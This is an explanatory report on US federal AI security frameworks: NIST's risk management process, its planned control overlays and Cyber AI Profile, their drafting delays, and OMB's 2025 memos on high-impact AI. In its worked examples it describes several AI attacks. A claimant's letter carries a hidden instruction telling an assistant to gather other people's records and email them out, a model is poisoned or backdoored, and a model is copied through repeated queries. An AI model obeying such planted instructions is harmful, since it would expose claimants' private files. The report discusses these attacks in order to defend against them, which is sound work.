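# Federal AI security frameworks: where they converge and why execution lags

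## What the frameworks are and what it means to carry one out

A federal AI security framework is a published set of security outcomes, safeguards or procedures for protecting the AI systems that US government agencies build, buy or depend on. Some frameworks legally bind agencies, while others are voluntary for agencies and companies. The systems range from chatbots that answer staff questions to software agents that open files, send messages and run code. They face ordinary computer security risks, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers, as well as risks specific to AI. For example, an attacker can hide an instruction in a document, and a model that reads the document may follow that instruction.

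Since 2025, federal bodies have issued a series of AI security frameworks, and industry groups and AI developers have written their own. Many overlap considerably because they draw on security documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards laboratory within the Commerce Department. A framework improves security only once its safeguards work on live systems, and getting them to work can take a long time after publication. How long depends partly on who ordered the safeguards and whether they had the authority to do so.

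On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. Both terms were still in use that December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI, which it takes from title 15 of the federal code (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*, 2026). Existing regulations and contracts also keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, 2026).

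### Who can bind whom

The main statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), codified in title 44 of the U.S. Code (2024). It makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's own systems, and those that contractors run for it, in proportion to the harm a breach could do. It also requires agency heads to follow standards from the Commerce Secretary, policies from the White House budget office, directives from Homeland Security and, for certain military and intelligence systems, separate rules from the President.

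The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agencies' security practices, sets policy through circulars and memoranda, and can hold an agency to account using powers that extend to its technology spending. OMB's policies affect private companies only indirectly, when an agency writes a requirement into a contract.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, handles the operational side. Congress gave the powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through CISA's director. CISA's main instrument is the binding operational directive (BOD), which requires agencies to guard against a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. In more urgent cases, the Secretary can issue an emergency directive telling an agency head to take any lawful action on a system that faces a substantial threat.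 OMB can revise or repeal a BOD that departs from its policies, and no BOD may conflict with the standards that Commerce issues on NIST's advice.

CISA's directives don't apply to what the U.S. Code calls national security systems, and OMB's role there is limited to general oversight and an annual report to Congress. The definition covers systems for intelligence work, cryptology related to national security, command of forces and weapons, along with systems under permanent protection because their contents are classified. It also covers systems critical to a military or intelligence mission, though routine payroll, finance and logistics software doesn't count as critical. Congress also excluded from CISA's directives other Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on the mission, and gave OMB's policy powers over them to the Secretary of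 Defense and the Director of National Intelligence.

The Committee on National Security Systems, whose members include defense, intelligence and civilian agencies, writes many of the rules for national security systems. The same AI product can therefore be subject to OMB and CISA rules at a benefits agency and to the committee's rules on a classified network.

NIST writes the documents that nearly everyone else refers to, but it can't order anyone to follow them. Under title 15 of the U.S. Code, it submits its security standards to the Secretary of Commerce and recommends how far to make them compulsory. The Secretary has six months to decide. Under title 40, the Secretary must make minimum security requirements binding, and the President may disapprove or change a standard but may not delegate that power.

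NIST mostly publishes guidelines rather than standards, and these guidelines are advisory unless another authority requires their use. Even its binding standards must allow alternative solutions and can't prescribe particular products. This makes sense for procurement, but it means two agencies can follow the same standard with quite different setups, and you can't tell from the standard which one works.

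Presidents usually direct all these bodies at once through an executive order. President Biden signed one on cybersecurity in May 2021, which the U.S. Code reprints in its notes. He gave NIST 60 days to publish security measures for critical software, including *least privilege*, which means giving an account only the access its task needs. OMB then had 30 days to take steps to make agencies comply. On paper, NIST guidance could be written and become mandatory in about three months. The order did not apply to national security systems until the Secretary of Defense, coordinating with the Director of National Intelligence and the Committee on National Security Systems, had adopted requirements at least as strong and a presidential memorandum had codified them. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security also assigns work to the committee, according to a machine-written summary in *Promoting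 Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

### The security process for a federal system

Agencies had a procedure for securing computer systems before anyone wrote rules for AI, and most of the AI texts build on it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-37, 2018) sets out the procedure, and its first version dates from 2005. A joint task force from the civilian, defense and intelligence communities wrote the current revision, which helps explain why agencies with separate chains of command share so much vocabulary. The publication is a guideline, but OMB's Circular A-130 requires agencies to use its process. Companies may use it voluntarily, and it applies to national security systems only if the officials in charge of them approve.

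NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) lists seven steps in the process: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI assistant that reads claimants' files and drafts letters for caseworkers to send.

In the *Prepare* step, the agency decides who does what and how much risk it will tolerate. One of the foundational tasks in a NIST quick-start guide (2024) is to name the people who will carry out the process.

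In the *Categorize* step, officials assess how much harm would follow if the information leaked, someone altered it, or the system went down. They rate the harm as low, moderate or high under a mandatory Commerce Department standard. Benefit files hold medical and financial details, so an AI assistant that reads them would be hard to rate as low.

In the *Select* step, the agency picks its controls, which are specific safeguards listed in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The catalog has well over a thousand entries, counting optional enhancements, and another compulsory Commerce standard directs agencies to it. Agencies start from a ready-made baseline for the system's level and then add, drop or adjust controls. A control overlay is a published set of these changes for a whole class of systems, and NIST has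 been writing overlays for AI.

*Implement.* Engineers put the controls in place and write down how they did it.

In the *Assess* step, an assessor checks whether the controls are in place, operate as intended and produce the desired result. A control can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third. The agency may have switched on logging for the assistant, and the logs may record every request, but they won't help anyone reconstruct a leak if they omit which files the model opened.

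In the *Authorize* step, a senior official decides whether the system may run. NIST's glossary entry *security authorization (to operate)* defines this authorization to operate (ATO) as a management decision in which the official explicitly accepts the risk to the agency. The entry *authorizing official* describes the signatory as someone who formally assumes responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. An official can therefore sign for a system with known weaknesses, normally with a dated plan for fixing them.

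*Monitor.* The agency keeps checking the controls and risks as long as the system runs. This step is harder for AI than for older software because a vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, leaving the agency with an assessment of the old model.

### Three NIST documents with similar names

The seven-step process is called the Risk Management Framework, or RMF. NIST also publishes an *AI* Risk Management Framework and a Cybersecurity Framework, and people regularly confuse the three. An agency or vendor that says it follows "the NIST framework" could mean any of them, so it helps to ask which one.

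The AI Risk Management Framework came out in January 2023. It covers the whole range of harm an AI system might do, including unfair decisions, unreliable output and loss of privacy, so security is only one part of it. It organizes the work under four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and accountability. *Map* means working out what the system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect. *Measure* means testing and tracking the risks, and *manage* means deciding which risks to act on and then acting on them. The framework doesn't lead to an ATO, and it has no catalog of controls comparable to SP 800-53. Wiley Rein describes NIST's AI standards and risk frameworks as voluntary. The renaming order hasn't changed this framework's title. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), an older topic page that now carries the new name, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

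The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in February 2024, covers security at a higher level than the RMF. It describes the results a well-protected organization of any kind should achieve, grouped under govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The AI framework also uses the word *govern*, which can cause confusion. An organization uses the Cybersecurity Framework by writing one profile of where it stands and another of where it wants to be. NIST can also write a profile for a whole field, as it is doing for AI. The framework began as voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure, but a 2017 executive order required agency heads to use it.

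The documents can be used together. One stated aim of the 2018 revision of the RMF was to show how an earlier version of the Cybersecurity Framework fits with it. An agency might use the AI framework to decide that its benefits assistant could harm claimants by exposing their files, the Cybersecurity Framework to set the goal that only authorized people and programs can reach those files, and the RMF to choose the controls, test them and get a signature. Only the RMF ends in a decision about a particular system, so a claim to follow it is easier to check than a claim to follow either of the others.

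### Issued, adopted, implemented, verified

Announcements about AI security tend to blur the differences between introducing a new standard, accepting it and showing through a test that it works. News reports can describe all three as progress on the same framework. Dividing the work into four stages makes the differences clear.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | A body has published the framework | The dated text, with its status as draft or final |
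| Adopted | An organization has formally decided or stated that it will follow the framework | A signed policy, a contract clause or a public commitment |
| Implemented | The safeguards are running on real systems | Settings, access lists and deployment records, with a count of the systems they cover |
| Verified | Someone has checked that the safeguards work | A dated test or assessment that names the assessor and gives the results |

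Execution means reaching both of the last two stages. The execution gap is the difference between adoption and execution. It can be a gap in coverage, as when an agency adopts a rule for forty systems but has it working on ten, or in time, as when a rule adopted in January isn't working everywhere until the following autumn.

Least privilege means giving the benefits assistant only the access caseworkers need it to have. It can read the current claimant's file and draft a letter, but it can't search other claimants' files or send email by itself. If a claimant uploads a letter with a hidden line telling the assistant to collect other people's records and email them to an outside address, the attack fails even if the model tries to follow the instruction, because its account can't open those records or send anything. Security people like this control because it doesn't depend on the model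 recognizing an attack.

Least privilege is a long-standing NIST control, listed as AC-6 in the SP 800-53 catalog, and it applies to programs that act for a user as well as to the user. It therefore arguably covered AI assistants before anyone wrote an AI-specific version, and a new overlay that includes it may add explanation and emphasis more than a new duty.

The agency adopts the control when its chief information officer signs a policy that AI assistants get only the access their task needs, or when the assistant's own security plan lists AC-6. The plan states what the agency intends to do, even if it is written in the present tense. A BOD binds the agency from the day CISA issues it, but the agency still has to adopt it by writing instructions for the people who run the systems.

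The permissions on the assistant's account on a given date show whether the policy has been implemented. They could diverge from the policy if, for example, the vendor's installer requests access to every file, an administrator grants it to get the pilot running, and no one later revokes it. The assistant could still read everything even though the policy remained in force.

To verify the control, an assessor would sign in as a caseworker, ask the assistant for a stranger's file, then plant a hidden instruction in a test document and see whether the assistant follows it. The written result should give the date, the system version and what failed. If the agency later connects the assistant to its email server, that result becomes outdated because the old test provides little evidence about the new setup.

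An ATO is some evidence of the last stage, because an assessment should come before it, but it is not proof. It records an official's decision to accept risk, and the accepted risk may be that the assistant's access is too broad. The assessment report is better evidence, but agencies seldom publish these reports. People outside the government can usually establish that a framework has been published and that an agency has adopted it. For the later stages, they have to rely on audits, official statistics and testimony. A lack of public evidence for those stages is weak evidence that the work has not been done, but no one can say that the work is complete without such evidence.

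FISMA requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security every year, and OMB must summarize the results for Congress by March 1. Those evaluations judge an agency's whole security program, usually from a sample of its systems, so an agency can get a good grade while using an AI assistant that nobody has tested.

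## NIST's control overlays and cybersecurity profile for AI

To test an AI assistant, an agency needs to know which safeguards to check and what counts as a pass. NIST has two projects that should help. It is writing control overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 catalog to particular kinds of AI system, and a Cybersecurity Framework profile, the Cyber AI Profile, which ranks security outcomes for organizations that use AI or face attackers who use it. Both projects date from 2025, but in late 2026 the main texts on NIST's project pages were still a preliminary draft of the profile and a twelve-page outline of one overlay.

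### How an overlay works

Any group can write an overlay, and overlays existed before the AI projects. NIST's slide deck *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) lists existing ones for industrial equipment, high-performance computers and national security systems, along with a CISA overlay for "high-value assets".

An overlay can add, drop or reword the controls in an SP 800-53 baseline. It can also fill in parameters, the blanks that many controls leave for the agency, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities, and add guidance on what a control means for a particular kind of system. An overlay may be a complete set of controls or a short list to use on top of a baseline.

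NIST's AI overlays will be short lists of controls. NIST (2026) assumes in its outline for predictive AI that the agency has rated its system as moderate impact and already applies the moderate baseline, so the overlay covers only the controls that address risks specific to that type of AI. An agency with several types of AI would use several overlays together.

*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), a webinar by two NIST staff members, explains how an overlay is made. The overlay's developers choose a use case, assess the risks that AI brings to it, and pick and adjust controls for those risks. The last step is to compare those controls with the ones an organization already runs. The worked example is model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model so that it behaves wrongly or contains a hidden backdoor. The webinar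 lists eleven controls against it, including least privilege, change control, integrity checks and supply chain protection.

These are ordinary safeguards, and NIST expects AI controls to be largely the same as those for other software. An agency would find its gaps in the comparison at the end, because few controls cover every part of a system. For example, an agency might check its server software for tampering every night but never check the model file.

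Like most NIST guidelines, the overlays will be advisory. NIST lets organizations borrow as much or as little from them as they like.

*COSAiS Use Cases* describes the five use cases NIST planned for its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project. The January 2026 outline divides them among four reports. Another report, IR 8605, will explain the method.

| Use case | What it covers | Planned report |
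|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Models that forecast from past data, for example in hiring or lending | IR 8605A |
| Adapting and using generative AI | Assistants and other models that produce text, images, audio or video on request | IR 8605B |
| Controls for AI developers | Links between SP 800-53 and NIST's existing guidance on secure development and misuse | IR 8605C |
| Using a single AI agent | A system that plans and acts with little human supervision | IR 8605D |
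| Using multiple AI agents | Several such systems working together | IR 8605D |

### Three controls from the outline

The outline describes two predictive AI systems. One uses sensor data to predict which machines will fail. The other scans résumés, predicts how well each candidate would do, and learns from later interviews and hires. NIST worked through 11 controls as examples and listed 48 more that it might include.

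Five of the eleven controls are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six go beyond it. NIST didn't change the wording of any of them. It added only guidance to ten, and for the eleventh it added guidance and proposed a parameter value.

Least privilege (AC-06) is one of the five. NIST links it to poisoning attacks on the model or its training data. If a single shared account runs the résumé screener, retrains it and stores its training data, anyone who steals that account can rewrite past hiring results and teach the model to favor certain résumés. NIST's guidance applies the control to models and data pipelines as well as to people and services. It suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that scores résumés and the program that monitors the model. The scoring service could then read the model without being able to change it. An assessor can check this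 from the access lists, but the check needs repeating because NIST expects access needs to change over the system's life.

Vulnerability scanning (RA-05) is the example with a parameter, the scan frequency, which SP 800-53 lets each agency set. For predictive AI, NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organization sets from its own risk assessment. The threat is again poisoning, since machine-learning libraries change often and a flaw in one could let an attacker alter the model. Tying scans to model changes makes sense because a fixed monthly scan could leave a retrained screener unexamined for weeks. But NIST's proposal sets the frequency only in part, since the agency still picks the interval and decides which changes are significant.

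The moderate baseline doesn't include SC-07(10), which covers preventing the removal of data from a system (exfiltration). The concern here is that an attacker could learn about the model by using it. Someone could submit thousands of slightly different résumés, record the scores and build a copy of the screener, or work out whether a particular person's file was in the training data. Each request looks like normal use, and a firewall set to detect large file transfers would probably miss the attack.

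NIST's guidance calls for extra protection once the system is in use, and for tests to find places where an attacker could plant data that makes later extraction easier. How often to test depends on how sensitive the data is and how much the agency relies on the system. NIST doesn't specify a test or a passing score, so two assessors could use different methods on the same system and reach opposite conclusions about whether it meets the control.

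### The Cyber AI Profile

The profile is organized around the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, which divides its six functions into 106 narrower outcomes called subcategories. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025, IR 8596) notes what AI changes about each subcategory from three angles, called focus areas.

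*Secure* is about protecting an organization's own AI systems, including their models, data and suppliers. *Defend* is about using AI in security work, for instance to pick out the serious alerts. *Thwart* deals with attackers who use AI. Megas and colleagues mention fake audio and video that make phishing more convincing, and agents that can carry out several phases of an attack on their own.

Each subcategory has a proposed priority in each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". An outcome rated 3 may be less urgent than the others, but the rating doesn't mean an organization can skip it. Where Megas and colleagues found nothing specific to AI, they note that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

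For example, subcategory GV.OC-05 calls for an organization to understand and communicate which outcomes, capabilities and services it depends on. For the benefits agency from the previous section, the *Secure* priority is 1. The agency should identify the business outcomes that rely on the assistant, such as letters going out on time, and tell the teams concerned. Caseworkers need to know how the assistant makes decisions, how to recognize its mistakes and what to do about them. The general notes add guardrails and backup plans because AI output is unpredictable.

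The priority is 2 under *Defend*. If the agency's security team uses AI to sort alerts, it should tell the relevant teams that it depends on the tool, have people check the output, and set a confidence threshold below which nobody acts on that output. The priority is 3 under *Thwart*, which has no considerations specific to AI.

This advice is sensible, and some of it is easy to overlook when a pilot project gradually becomes something an office can't work without. But it is hard to verify whether an agency follows it. An assessor could review an agency's list of dependencies and a training slide and still not know whether a caseworker can spot an incorrect letter.

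Megas and colleagues describe setting the priorities as subjective, drawing on field observations and expert judgment. A high priority can also mean different things in different columns. The outcome on legal and regulatory requirements gets a 3 under *Secure* and a 1 under *Defend*, where the listed opportunities include using AI to summarize legal requirements and speed up audits. An agency that worked through all the 1s would mix urgent protections with ideas for new tools.

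### Using the profile and the overlays together

According to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST started the overlay project in response to feedback from the profile's first workshop. The profile helps an organization decide which outcomes to work on first, and the overlays are meant to explain how to implement the controls behind those outcomes. Each row of the profile lists the numbers of related SP 800-53 controls, which Megas and colleagues copied unchanged from NIST's existing general mapping. An overlay would supply the AI-specific guidance on those controls.

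For example, an agency that prioritized the CSF outcome on access permissions, which includes least privilege, would find AC-06 among the related controls. It would then turn to the overlay for advice on separate identities for training and scoring, which an engineer can set up and an assessor can test.

Other rows in the profile list only controls that the overlay does not cover. None of the five controls listed for GV.OC-05 is among the 59 that the outline works through or proposes. They concern tasks such as defining the mission and managing suppliers, which NIST assumes in the overlays that an organization's existing security program will handle. This division of labor is reasonable for a large department, but a small agency with a limited security program would get a high-priority outcome from the profile and no AI-specific help from the overlay in achieving it.

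### The drafting record

| Date | Overlays | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | Concept paper |
| April 2025 | | First workshop |
| August 14, 2025 | Concept paper | |
| December 16, 2025 | | Preliminary draft, with comments due January 30 |
| January 8, 2026 | Outline for predictive AI, with comments due February 13 | |
| January 14, 2026 | Discussion at the profile's second workshop | Second workshop |
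| April 28 to May 12, 2026 | | Three online working sessions |
| August 3, 2026 | | Reports on both workshops |
| October 20, 2026 | New name: Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) | |
| November 14, 2026 | | Project page status: "Reviewing Comments" |
| December 2, 2026 | Project page announces no public draft | |

NIST has moved its target for the first overlay several times. After the April 2025 workshop, NIST researcher Martin Stanley expected an overlay in six months to a year and the profile in nine months to a year, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands*. NIST then set a goal of early fiscal 2026, which began on October 1, 2025. In the January 2026 outline, it promised drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A by the third fiscal quarter, which ended on June 30. It planned to finish the whole series in 2027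 if resources allowed.

Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports new dates given in May 2026 by Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group. She expected the draft overlay for predictive AI that summer and the one for agents in late summer or early fall. The next version of the profile was also due that summer, pending agency approval. In January, NIST had planned to release the report on agents last, but it was now trying to get to it much sooner.

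NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's page, still listed no public draft of any overlay on December 2, 2026, 475 days after the concept paper. NIST staff had updated the page with the new name on October 20, and they would probably have added a summer draft if there had been one, but the page has no news items between the January outline and that update. NIST also announces drafts elsewhere, so this is not proof. The evidence on the cybersecurity profile is similar. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, as the project page is now called, still listed the comments as under review on November 14, more than nine months after the comment deadline.

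The profile's pace isn't unusual for NIST. On December 2, 2026, NIST announced a second public draft of its profile for semiconductor manufacturing, 22 months after the first (NIST, 2026). NIST also published other security documents while the AI drafts were due. In September it released a draft profile for agencies that use a type of mobile network (*Open Radio Access Networks (O-RAN) CSF Profile for Federal Agencies*, 2026). In November it published a report on a workshop about AI incidents held less than six months earlier (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026).

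So a general halt in publishing can't explain the delay. NIST had made the profile's date depend on agency approval and the overlays' dates depend on available resources. Either condition could have caused the delay, as could the large number of comments.

### What commenters and workshop participants wanted

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary profile at the January workshop and during the written comment period. In a preview of the results, NIST reported that participants supported the project and thought it filled a gap, though many wanted more on agents. Early written comments, which NIST showed at the workshop, had also asked for guidance on multi-agent systems and on the new ways attackers can get in when a model can use tools. Other early commenters wanted auditable AI tracking and testing, and wanted the CSF outcomes to cover deepfakes directly.

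Workshop participants also described testing as a common difficulty and discussed benchmarks, performance metrics and certification. They suggested cryptographic signing and an AI "bill of materials", a list of what went into a system, so that a buyer could check the system's origin. They wanted the document itself to be available as a workbook that readers can filter and in a version that software can read.

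Some of the requests conflict. Participants didn't want guidelines so specific that they would soon go out of date, but they did want use cases, worked examples and help with implementation. Help with implementation matters most to small organizations and those already struggling to keep up. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time and the demand for specific, risk-based guidance among the main themes. The two-document design is a fair answer, since the profile can stay general while the overlays go into detail and change more often, but it works only if NIST publishes the overlays.

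NIST used the spring working sessions to discuss changes. NIST (2026) planned the first session around the wording of the priorities and considerations, and the second around agents and *zero trust*, an approach in which a system checks every request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. The third covered formats for different readers.

NIST had its own basic questions about the overlays for the January workshop. It asked whether the moderate baseline captures the risks of AI systems at all, and what might replace it as a starting point. It also asked whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which an overlay becomes too large to use. The predictive overlay could already have 59 controls. NIST also asked whether new AI risks belong in the overlays or in the SP 800-53 catalog, because agencies need the catalog to stay stable.

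The choice of baseline matters because the overlays' short lists make sense only for an agency that already has everything else in place. If NIST chose a different baseline, it would have to add or remove controls throughout the series, which would be awkward after publishing four volumes.

### What an agency can use in the meantime

The SP 800-53 controls already apply to AI systems, and NIST points to its existing procedures for assessing them. A notice in the preliminary profile allows federal agencies to use the profile's concepts and methods before the companion publications are complete. Current requirements stay in force until then. The outline carries less authority because it is a discussion draft, but engineers can still follow its advice on separate identities.

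An agency can also do a smaller version of NIST's work, using the method from the webinar. It can pick the attacks that fit its system from AI 100-2, NIST's published list of attacks on machine learning, then match them to catalog controls and look for gaps. Developers can use SP 800-218A, on secure development of generative AI, and AI 800-1, a draft on managing misuse. In October, NSA (2026) announced incident practices that it had issued jointly with NIST and other agencies.

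The benefits agency would still have little help with its most obvious problem, which is that a claimant's letter could contain a hidden instruction to its generative assistant. Pillitteri and Vassilev listed this attack, indirect prompt injection, among the risks for the generative overlay, but they worked out controls only for model poisoning. The outline covers predictive AI. The agency can borrow from it on access rights but would have to devise its own test for hidden instructions.

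### Slow drafting and the cost of waiting

NIST has good reasons to take its time. Agencies copy control text into security plans, assessors write tests around it and vendors design products to match, so a mistake in a final overlay would be hard to undo. Commenters also found weaknesses, above all the thin treatment of agents. Agencies have some protection while they wait, because most of the controls for AI are the same as for other software.

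Most of this is an argument for *finalizing* late, and a much weaker one for holding back drafts, which bind no one and which NIST can label as unfinished. Pillitteri herself argued for early drafts in May. She wanted to issue the overlays one after another, so that lessons from each could improve the rest, and to get something out quickly "because we realize adoption is happening now", as Washington Technology quoted her. Without a first draft, NIST can't learn how agencies use an overlay and apply those lessons to later ones.

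The best argument on the other side is that staff time is limited. The preliminary profile alone drew more than 1,400 comments that staff must read. A team that released five drafts in quick succession might spend the following year sorting comments without finishing any of them. Outsiders can't easily judge how close NIST is to that limit. NIST could reduce the load by publishing more worked controls like those in the outline, a few at a time, starting with hidden instructions and agents' access to tools.

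Until NIST publishes its overlays, each agency that deploys AI has to interpret the controls for itself. Some will do it well, but others will miss attacks that don't resemble ordinary hacking, such as copying a model by repeatedly querying it. Assessors will also have no common text to judge agencies against. When the overlays appear, agencies whose interpretations differ from NIST's will have to rewrite their security plans and test again.

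Waiting for an overlay does more harm for some controls than for others. Without one, an agency may never think to add SC-07(10) and the other controls outside the moderate baseline. But an agency gains nothing by waiting to apply least privilege (AC-06), which is already in the baseline. Nothing in the comments or workshop themes that NIST has described suggests that its advice on AC-06 will change much, so an agency can restrict its assistant's account this week.

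## OMB's rules for high-impact AI in civilian agencies

OMB can order agencies to act on AI security, while NIST can only advise them. On April 3, 2025, OMB director Russell Vought signed memoranda M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to put minimum safeguards on their most consequential AI uses, which OMB calls *high-impact*, or stop those uses.

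In M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) also told agencies to speed up AI adoption and remove bureaucratic requirements that hinder it. The memo covers independent regulators as well as cabinet departments. It doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the safeguards for high-impact AI.

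### Which systems count as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
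- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use meet this definition, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, hiring and firing federal staff, and deciding who gets benefits. An official who thinks a system on the list is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can revisit that decision at any time.

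Whether the benefits agency's assistant is high-impact depends largely on whether its output is a "principal basis" for the agency's decisions. It probably isn't high-impact if it drafts letters announcing decisions that caseworkers have already made, but it probably is if the agency asks it whether claimants still qualify and caseworkers usually accept the answer. It can be high-impact even if a caseworker approves each answer, because the definition applies with or without human oversight. An attacker could steal the same files whether the assistant drafts letters or assesses eligibility, but the definition depends on how the agency uses the output, so a system can hold very sensitive data and still fall outside the rules.

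Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow, called OMB's definition of high-impact AI "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. But that test would cover far more systems, including many office chatbots, and OMB wanted to keep requirements to a minimum.

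### The seven minimum practices

| Practice | What the agency must do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks | Quality |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and rights; get an independent review; have an official sign for the risk | Rights and quality |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for harm to performance, security, privacy and rights, and for changes in the system or its use | Security, quality and rights |
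| Operator training | Teach staff to interpret the output, act on it and manage its risks | Quality |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable and, where practicable, add a fail-safe | Safety and quality |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Rights |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | Rights and quality |

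Security appears by name only in the monitoring practice. The testing practice doesn't specifically require agencies to test for deliberate manipulation, so an agency could test its assistant on a thousand ordinary claims, get good results and never try a hidden instruction. A careful agency would still test for manipulation, because the memo lists it among the things that make AI risky. Some other practices help indirectly. For example, a fail-safe can limit the damage from an attack as well as an ordinary mistake.

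Agencies handle most of the security work through the authorization to operate (ATO). Vought excludes the security of training data and model inputs from the risks the memo addresses, and reminds agencies that AI systems still need an ATO. High-impact AI therefore needs one official to accept the risks of the particular use and another to accept the security risk of the system it runs on.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that OMB's AI guidance doesn't fully address the main privacy risks, such as AI revealing personal details from raw data (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

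### Waivers, pilots and stopping a system

The chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after coordinating with other officials. The officer has to explain in writing, using a risk assessment of that system, why following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision and must recertify each waiver every year. The officer must also report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, but the memo doesn't require OMB's approval. The agency has to publish a summary.

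Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt in or out where possible. Agencies must still apply those practices to pilots where practicable.

If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", but it can keep the rest of the system running. For instance, the benefits agency could turn off eligibility recommendations and keep the letter-drafting feature.

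The memo has no procedure for extending the deadline. An agency that wasn't ready in April 2026 could grant a waiver, scale the use back to a pilot or stop it. It could also decide that the use wasn't high-impact after all, which would usually be the easiest option.

### Buying AI under M-25-22

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to bring in specialists from several fields, assess whether a purchase is likely to involve high-impact uses, and test competing products as far as practicable. These rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to older contracts once an agency renews or extends them.

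Contracts must let the agency check the system regularly. An agency's independent evaluations must use data that the agency has defined and that the vendor shouldn't be able to see. Contracts must also bar the vendor from training commercial models on non-public agency data without explicit consent. Other required terms make it easier to switch vendors, and ensure compliance with the minimum practices. The memo repeats that AI systems need an ATO before deployment.

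The terms on updates are weaker because OMB asks agencies only to consider requiring vendors to warn them before adding new AI features, so an agency may not learn that its assessment is out of date. The rules also exclude common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

The two memos define high-impact AI slightly differently. M-25-21 covers AI that is "a principal basis" for a decision, while a footnote in M-25-22, the purchasing memo, uses "the primary basis". M-25-21's wording is broader because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. M-25-22 refers to M-25-21 for the definition, so the broader wording should prevail, but a contracting officer who reads only M-25-22 might miss some systems.

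Agencies have been slow to learn from each other's purchases. GAO reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the General Services Administration (GSA) and Veterans Affairs. It recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons learned, and all four agreed. Leaders at each agency said existing policies did not prompt them to collect lessons, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). M-25-22 had already directed GSA to build a shared repository for such information.

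### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had to publish compliance plans by September 30, 2025, and the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act also had to publish AI strategies. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found that the plans cited many of the same barriers to using AI but varied widely in how they approached high-impact uses.

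Agencies next had to inventory their AI uses. After a 43-day government shutdown, the administration moved the publication date from December 2, 2025, to January 28, 2026. The combined inventory lists 3,611 uses outside the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105 percent increase over 2024, while FedScoop reports nearly 70 percent. The figures differ because they start from different 2024 totals. Neither reliably measures the growth in agencies' AI use. NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425 mainly because the agency began reporting research projects.

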